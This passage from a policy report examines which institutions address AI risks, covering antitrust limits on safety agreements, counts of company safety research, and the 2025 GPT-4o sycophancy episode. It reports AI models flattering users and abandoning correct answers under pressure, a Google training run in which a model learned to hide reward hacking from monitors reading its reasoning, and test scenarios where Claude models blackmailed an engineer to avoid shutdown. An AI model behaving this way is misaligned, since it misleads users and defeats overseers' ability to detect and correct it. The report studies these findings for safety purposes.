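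One of the Chamber's experts said that authorities lack the expertise to decide how much competition to give up for safety, and that the law may not let them try. The expert cited a Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety and lost. An AI agreement that prevented a disaster might fail for the same reason if its benefits had nothing to do with competition. A business review letter would not fully solve this, because it does not stop consumers from suing.

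Only Congress could remove that risk. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in 2026. But no exemption had become law when the consumers sued in September.

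Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That article describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

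Competition authorities' suspicion of safety agreements between AI companies is reasonable, because industries have often used safety as an excuse to set standards that keep rivals out. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on when to release them, since companies would still compete to improve their models and customers could still choose between them.

Companies have even less certainty in Europe, where they have to judge for themselves whether a safety agreement is legal. Constantin reports that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only informal safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

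A government could avoid the problem by setting the limits itself. Companies that obey a law on testing or release dates don't need an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this kind of regulation to any exemption. The American government has so far kept its testing framework voluntary, so companies that want a common pace still have to risk a lawsuit.

### What the authorities can cover

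In a slow future, hospitals, utilities and governments could gradually come to depend on a few suppliers of chips, computing and models. Competition authorities are responsible for noticing this. They have strong legal powers, but thresholds and deadlines can stop them from using those powers until the dependence is hard to reverse. They can do little about another part of the problem, the loss of human skills, because hospital staff can forget how to work without AI even if ten companies sell it.

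Competition authorities have a fairly durable motive, since the law requires them to protect competition and rival companies complain when they don't, though changes of leadership affect which cases they choose. They are largely independent of the safety community, because governments fund them and their laws are much older than the field of AI safety. For concentrated AI markets, f could plausibly be about 0.4.

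For an easy-alignment future, f is probably below 0.05, because the authorities can limit a company's market power but have little control over how a government uses obedient AI. Their work could even reduce safety if fear of lawsuits stops companies from agreeing to slow down. A safety funder could address this fairly cheaply by paying antitrust lawyers to draft a specific agreement on testing and help the companies submit it to the Justice Department. The department would then have to respond to an actual plan instead of a general request for an exemption.

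## What AI companies publish on safety

Antitrust law limits the agreements AI companies can make with one another, but each company decides what safety research to do. Companies have a commercial interest in making models obedient, and their publications are evidence of whether that interest extends to preventing the harm obedient models could do in an easy-alignment future.

### Eighty papers from three companies

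In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took papers from the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then assigned each paper to one category and forecast how the companies' interest in each category would change.

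| Approach | Aim | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where judging is hard | 31 (39%) | No large decline |
| Interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings in human terms | 19 (24%) | No large decline |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 (11%) | No large decline |
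| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire power | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Honesty | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer than today's | 2 (3%) | Continued neglect |
| Model organisms | Build misaligned models in order to study them | 1 (1%) | Continued neglect |
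| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 (0%) | Continued neglect |

Delaney and colleagues based their forecast on three incentives for companies to do safety research. It can give a company a reputation for safety that attracts customers and staff, help it comply with regulation, and make its products more useful. RLHF, or training on human ratings, serves all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or give criminal advice and much better at answering questions. They expected companies to prefer RLHF to more speculative kinds of human feedback, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges.

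They also warned that a company with a reason to do research may not have a reason to do it well. Companies want evaluations that show their models are safe, so they may design tests that are too easy to pass. Outside testers who depend on the companies for business may do the same.

### The three approaches that were supposed to stay neglected

A model organism of misalignment is a fairly simple AI system that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study the trait and test remedies, much as biologists use mice. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would mostly avoid this work. News of a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public or encourage new regulation, and a court might be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had demonstrated the danger. The work also seemed unlikely to improve a product.

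Multi-agent safety deals with harm that can arise even when each AI system works properly on its own. Pricing programs may learn to keep prices high together, and in 2010 interactions between trading programs contributed to a crash that briefly erased roughly a trillion dollars from the stock market. When several companies' systems cause a failure together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company risks little damage to its reputation. However, Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built more agents.

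Safety by design is research into alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. One version would prove mathematically that a system's risk is below some limit. Another, called agent foundations, tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely enough to build safe systems on them. This research could take many years and probably wouldn't help with a company's next product.

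Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, recommended that governments and philanthropists fill the gaps.

### What the count missed

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, by complaining that the study's count had missed about half of the company's interpretability work from the period. He listed three papers and two blog posts, plus two papers that would qualify under a looser definition. A co-author of the study replied that neither of their search methods would have found the papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently.

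Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24 to 30 percent of the total, still behind human feedback at 36 percent. An incomplete search distorts the categories near zero more. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that DeepMind had published work relevant to multi-agent safety, including Melting Pot, a set of scenarios that test how well AI agents cooperate. This work didn't count because of details such as the first author's employer or the words in the title, so the table's zero for multi-agent safety doesn't mean that the companies had done no relevant work.

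Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, objected to counting papers at all. He thought research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety overall, which a count of company papers can't confirm or refute.

### How the forecast has held up

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) extends Stein-Perlman's list to give a newer count of papers that could help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. The same three companies published 34 such papers in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026. These totals combine all approaches, so testing the forecast means looking at each approach separately.

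Model organisms have not stayed neglected. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behavior in models, lists earlier examples with secret triggers, models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and models that tampered with their own rewards. Some of this work came from outside the companies, but OpenAI has studied closely related questions. Its *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) investigated why training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in many others. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the worry that models trained on stories about misaligned AI will imitate them.

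The incentives changed because companies found a use for the research. Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model, and three found it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods from that exercise later informed audits of production models. A company that has to check its models before release benefits from practicing on one with a known flaw.

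A reader of Stein-Perlman's post noticed another weakness in the forecast. If researchers try to build a deceptive model and find it difficult, they have evidence that alignment is easy, which weakens the case for regulation. A company that expects alignment to be easy might therefore want to do the research. The results may not be reliable, though. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that findings about these models' inner workings depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models.

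The forecast for multi-agent safety was partly right. Through March 2025 there was still very little company research on the safety of AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) then considered what could happen when AI agents trade with one another too fast for people to oversee, including economic crises and greater inequality. Three months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argued that general intelligence might first appear in groups of limited agents that together could do what none could do alone. For example, one agent might search for information, another write code and a third handle payments. Testing each agent separately would miss the danger posed by the group. The paper proposes controlled markets for such agents, with audits and records of each agent's reputation.

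Both papers came largely from Google DeepMind, which was already the most active of the three companies on the subject. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced that the company and several philanthropic and public funders would give outside researchers up to $10 million. One of those funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation, explained the purpose in *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, saying it expects market forces to solve some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps". That is close to the original forecast, except that a company is now helping to pay for the work.

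The forecast was most accurate about safety by design. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. These figures cover all authors, so company incentives can't fully explain the decline. Agent foundations is also only part of safety by design, and because the field grew fast, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. The British government has put £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

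The remaining forecasts are harder to check. Company research on human feedback and evaluations kept growing until at least early 2025, as predicted. But later counts group power-seeking and deception with alignment in general, so it is hard to tell whether research on those subjects grew. Unlearning still appeared to be a small research area in Arb Research's 2025 review.

Delaney and colleagues expected three approaches to stay neglected. One grew quickly, one grew at a single company, and one stayed small. They reasoned carefully about incentives but left out the values of the companies' staff because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research, though they noted that Anthropic might keep building model organisms even against its commercial interest. Small groups of motivated researchers can start a line of work whose results a company may later find it needs.

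This should make safety funders less confident in their predictions of what others will neglect or cover. A funder who backed model organisms in 2024 may have duplicated some company work, but would have found out when the companies published it. Funders get no such warning if they wrongly assume that companies will cover a subject, because companies don't announce what they aren't researching.

### Research on models in use

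Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on developing safe models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also covered research on what happens after release. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

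They also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers matched. Low percentages are unsurprising, since most papers on generative AI are not about safety. It is more interesting that universities, which have no chatbot sales to protect, did only slightly better.

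The subjects companies publish on fit their incentives better than their total number of papers does. After dividing credit among co-authors, Strauss and colleagues counted 24 company papers and 28 university papers on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. On misinformation, they counted eight from companies and 53 from universities. Customers complain when a model makes up a court case, but a customer who uses one to write a thousand misleading posts may be satisfied with the result.

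Only six company papers dealt with behavioral effects, a category that includes persuasion and sycophancy. That count is too high, because the search also included reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task. The search found no papers from companies or universities on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. It may have missed some, because its terms included "addictive" but not "addiction", "attachment" or "companion".

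Strauss and colleagues also found that companies now leave research on bias to academics. This gap is less worrying than the others because bias is the largest subject in AI ethics research.

They blame both commercial pressure and people worried about existential risk, who in their view taught companies to look for danger inside the model instead of in its uses. If so, the safety community helped create a gap that it now hopes others will fill. But the evidence is mostly about where alignment research came from, and commercial pressure could explain much of the same pattern, because a company can improve a model's training without asking whether its best customers use the product too much.

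### Who can see how people use the models

Lack of data may explain why universities do little better than companies. A model's behavior depends on the software around it, the instructions it receives and how long someone talks to it. Suppose a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night for a year. Each reply might pass a safety test even as the teenager gradually stops seeing friends. The company could study the whole year of conversations, but an outside researcher usually has to rely on press reports, experiments with the public product or the few available collections of chat logs.

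Strauss and colleagues argue that secrecy is rational for companies, because their logs might contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. The incentive for secrecy has probably become stronger since they wrote. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Lawsuits give a company a reason to fix its product, but they also discourage it from publishing a study of how often the problem occurs.

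Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access to companies' logs. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would first add statistical noise to the logs to protect individual users. They would also get some legal protection for sharing data, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. The noise could hide rare cases, which may be the most serious ones, so auditors would probably need access to some individual conversations.

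Companies don't always know how people use their models either. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered people who used its app but not businesses that built products on its models, according to Strauss and colleagues. Military use can be even harder to follow. According to the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a person made the final decision. This ignorance would be especially dangerous in an easy-alignment future.

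### The work that companies don't publish

Companies can reasonably answer that papers show only part of their safety work. Publishing defenses against attackers may help the attackers, and publishing methods that make models both safer and more capable may help a competitor. A count of papers can also easily miss results that appear only in informal updates, such as those on OpenAI's alignment research blog.

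OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides good evidence for this reply. It describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It was acting on evidence from real use, as Strauss and colleagues want, but outsiders learned about the failures only because OpenAI chose to describe them.

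OpenAI also regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has stopped, and the Future of Life Institute counts these reports in the company's favor. They help defenders recognize similar attacks, but they can cover only the misuse OpenAI detected.

The reply is weaker for harm to ordinary users. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical reports and system cards in which companies describe their models' abilities and risks, covering seven model families from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and harmful content appeared throughout, and attention to hacking and weapons grew over the last two years, but there was little about addiction or deskilling. Among about 18,000 papers published at the leading AI conferences in 2025, they found only 10 on harm to thinking or mental health. Two of these were about addiction and none about deskilling.

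Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, which they admit are based largely on their own perception. One is that some harms are easier to see. A tester can recognize a racist sentence in a single reply but can't tell from one reply that a doctor is forgetting how to diagnose patients. Another is that the law already covers discrimination and illegal content. They also see little commercial reason for a company to encourage people to use its product less.

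The companies give outside researchers some help. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic usually gives safety researchers $1,000 in credits for using its models, and OpenAI offers up to $1,000. OpenAI has also committed $7.5 million to an alignment fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind distributes $5 million to $15 million a year through a fund. Credits and grants let researchers run more experiments, but don't give them data on how people use the models.

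Outsiders can't easily check how the companies build their models either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training data size for several of them. A company may be doing important safety work in private, as it claims, but a safety funder has little way to judge how much of the problem that work covers.

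### Where commercial motives run out

Companies cover the technical side of an easy-alignment future well. They have the models, computers and staff, and can put a successful method into a product within months. In 2026, OpenAI found that adding a small amount of training on beneficial traits improved a model's behavior beyond the examples it trained on. Customers want reliable models, so this work would continue without the safety community. f could be 0.8 or higher for making models do what their developers intend, but this problem also needs the least extra help in an easy-alignment future. OpenAI leaves open which values AI should have and says society has to decide.

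Companies also have reasons to prevent misuse, because a serious attack could damage their reputation and bring regulation. But their efforts are very uneven, which matters because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no qualifying safety papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. For misuse, f might be about 0.4.

The motive is also less reliable when safety would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The institute notes that some of the companies cited what their competitors might do. Publishing a paper is a much smaller sacrifice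 than delaying a model, so steady research output is weak evidence that a company would act on an inconvenient result.

Some of the companies' safety research also depends on people from the safety community. All three companies in the 2024 study began partly as efforts to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Their researchers now mentor newcomers in MATS, a safety training program that includes model organisms among its subjects. The companies pay for much of this work, but a company without such people might do less of it. A safety funder could therefore be more confident in leaving RLHF to others than in leaving them research on deceptive models.

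For effects on users and society, f is probably below 0.1. More grants would help only a little, because the researchers they funded would still lack access to the conversation logs. Laws or contracts giving independent researchers that access could achieve more, since universities already have people who want to study the logs.

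## Flattering chatbots: a visible fault and who corrected it

AI companies publish little on how their chatbots affect users, but they might still fix a fault that users can see for themselves. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or the users' own interests, is a good test of this because people notice it and sometimes reward it. If Shlegeris was right that everyday use exposes misaligned AI, companies should be getting rid of sycophancy. But if Wentworth was right that training hides problems, they may be removing only the kind that users complain about.

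### Five days in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

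OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the chatbot's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the explanation "relatively thin" but thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

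The second explanation, on May 2, gave much more detail. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use customers' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

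Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no test before release measured it. When the testers' impressions conflicted with its metrics, OpenAI went with the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests before each release, to let some users try new models early, and to delay a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when it could not measure them precisely.

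OpenAI's quick response supports Shlegeris, but safety researchers had identified the fault well before April 2025. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the research back to Perez and colleagues, who found in 2023 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and to Sharma and colleagues, who then studied flattery in five AI assistants. Many of these researchers worked at Anthropic and belonged to the safety community. OpenAI's own published rules for its models also discouraged flattery, but the company added a test for it to its release process only after some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users complained.

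### How approval becomes flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight w and quality has the rest, the frank reply wins when

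0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w > 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

This is true when w is below about 43 percent. If several small changes together raise the weight of approval from 40 to 45 percent, training starts to favor the flattering reply, though nobody intended that. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar shift. It believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

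The thumbs-down button is useful because people usually press it when something has gone wrong. The thumbs-up button is less reliable because the user presses it before putting any savings into the business. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with bad business advice. It might not help a user like the lonely teenager in the earlier example, who may stay satisfied with the chatbot.

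### Some users wanted it back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less effusive, and many users complained that it had lost the personality they were attached to. Some described the change as the killing of an AI model, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Altman later acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people's mental health had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

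So customers pushed OpenAI in opposite directions within a few months, objecting first to flattery so crude that it made the product embarrassing, and then to losing a warmth that many of them had enjoyed.

Research on what people want from a chatbot is also divided. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The study's 2025 preprint reports that sycophancy also increased participants' trust in the model, which gives companies a reason to keep it.

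In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found little demand for more sycophantic chatbots. Their 1,500 participants made choices about matters such as investments, charity and public policy, some after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

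The ordinary chatbot in this experiment offered 63 percent more arguments for a user's initial preference than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from that preference, on average, and made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information outweighed the flattery. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite effect.

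Both studies can be right. A person dividing money between shares and bonds has little pride at stake and may welcome a counterargument, but someone who has just quarreled with a sister may prefer to hear that the sister was wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one designed to avoid sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann also had a group that talked to no chatbot, so their result is better evidence on whether AI advice does more good than harm, at least for unemotional decisions. Neither experiment followed people who talk to a chatbot every day for months.

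### The people who were harmed

Reports of ChatGPT reinforcing users' delusions began before the April update, as *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out, so withdrawing the update could not have ended the problem. Later research on chat logs from psychologically harmed users found high rates of sycophantic messages. This does not show that the flattery caused the harm, because chatbots may also agree more with people in distress.

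The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI as of December 1. In the Lebanese family's suit, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The families are still finding out whether courts can hold an AI developer legally responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes.

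On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of the claims resemble those that states settled with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The Meta settlement probably encouraged the attorneys general, since it showed that states could win concessions from a large technology company.

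The federal government began by gathering information. In September 2025 the FTC, which protects consumers as well as competition, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and Character Technologies. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b), the same power it used to study AI partnerships, which let it demand information but not impose penalties.

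The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is more serious because it concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation could force companies to change their models, but flattery is not among its reported subjects.

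Some states have passed laws without waiting for the courts. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people in some circumstances that they are talking to a machine. California also lets injured users sue. These rules address emergencies and confusion about what a chatbot is, but they do not limit how agreeable it may be.

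Most of this pressure came from people outside the five communities that supposedly cover such futures. Families and journalists brought the harm to public attention, and private lawyers and state officials are trying to make companies pay for it. The main exception is the FTC, which is using consumer protection powers that many competition authorities elsewhere lack.

### Whether the fault has shrunk

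The most demanding recent test, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), studied how AI models respond to a user who never concedes. Another AI model played the user, who held a mistaken belief and made a new one-sentence argument for it in each turn. A separate AI judge recorded a collapse if the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Each tested model faced 100 questions based on factual errors and 100 based on stereotypes, with up to 25 turns per question.

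| Model | Factual errors: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have received a perfect score on stereotypes if the test had stopped after five turns. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better than they stick to facts because companies explicitly train them not to endorse prejudice, but give them no similar training for facts. Users who appeal to emotion may be most at risk, since emotional appeals weakened a model's position 44 percent of the time in their results, compared with 20 percent for appeals to logic.

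The models often seem to have had the correct answer when they gave in. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in on the 12th turn. In its written reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply didn't include one. Among the three commercial models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 87 percent of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the type of question.

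Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. They also include cases, at most eight in 100, in which the model did not have the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge and could have favored its own results, but a human checker agreed with 88 percent of its verdicts in a sample.

Tang and colleagues did not test older models in the same way, so their study does not measure the trend. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the arguments in each reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's preference than against it. This tendency had increased slightly since 2024, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

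Individual companies' results are mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy. The average rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48, so the newest generation was no better than the oldest. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 in Anthropic's audit, slightly better than Opus 5's 1.77. Each average comes from about 4,000 automated investigations, but Anthropic designed the audit and was evaluating its own models.

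OpenAI corrected the extreme flattery of April 2025 within days. More than a year later, every model Conlon and Schwardmann tested still showed ordinary flattery, which had not clearly declined. This is roughly what Wentworth's argument implies for a fault that most users tolerate.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Flattery is at least visible in a model's replies. Wentworth claims more broadly that training can remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. Google published unusually direct evidence of this in October 2026.

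The evidence concerns reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score. A coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it to catch this kind of cheating. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to that written reasoning as well.

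*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent is a fair measure of how many more shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had become worse.

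In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

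This supports Wentworth's claim that training can hide a fault, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Google analyzed a single small run that was not part of any model it sells. The penalty also applied to the model's private reasoning, whereas ordinary human feedback mostly concerns its replies, so training on thumbs-up ratings may work differently. Google's researchers still found the fault by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, and Google then told the public.

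The finding also affects how much outsiders can learn about flattery. Tang and colleagues could only tell that models were giving up correct answers without having been persuaded because the models' reasoning was still readable and fairly honest. If a company trained its models to sound sincere in their reasoning too, the models might appear persuaded on the same test.

### Ethical training that carries over

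Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It examines a fault that the company had found in its own tests. In a fictional scenario, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation. Misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

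They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI itself was never tempted, so these examples were much less like the tests. This set had one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger one but worked as well, and the resulting model did best on a separate, broader audit of its behavior. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

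Part of this research supports Wentworth. Anthropic had trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Judged only by their blackmail scores, the two models would have seemed about equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

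The rest of the research suggests that hiding is not inevitable. A company can sometimes train a model on material very different from the test, then check it on situations left out of the training. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning shortcuts that its training rewards, which was the problem in Google's run. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and even their broadest audit covers a limited number of situations.

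Anthropic's safety researchers looked for the fault without a customer complaint to prompt them, found it, and decided that a good test score was not enough. Google's discovery likewise depended on staff who checked for something no user had reported.

### Which faults companies correct

Commercial pressure works well on faults that ordinary users can see and dislike. It gave OpenAI the motive and the means to fix the April update in less than a week, without help from a regulator. For such faults, f could be 0.8 or higher.

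It works much less well on flattery that users accept or enjoy. The companies' success with stereotypes suggests that they could reduce this flattery, but a model noticeably less agreeable than its competitors may lose customers. f is probably about 0.2 for this milder flattery and the dependence it may encourage. It may be closer to 0.4 for suicides and other severe harm, because lawsuits give companies a financial reason to act. However, a court needs an identifiable victim, and someone who slowly loses the habit of hearing disagreement is unlikely to sue.

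Commercial pressure works least well on faults that training hides, because customers don't know to complain about them. The companies do study such faults, but largely through people who came from the safety community or share its concerns, so f might be only 0.1 or 0.2.

Better measurement would raise these figures fairly cheaply. Tang and colleagues limited each part of their test to 100 questions because of the cost of running the models. A safety funder could pay for larger versions, repeat them on every major release and keep some questions secret so that companies could not train their models to pass.

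## Loss of human influence when AI does what it is told

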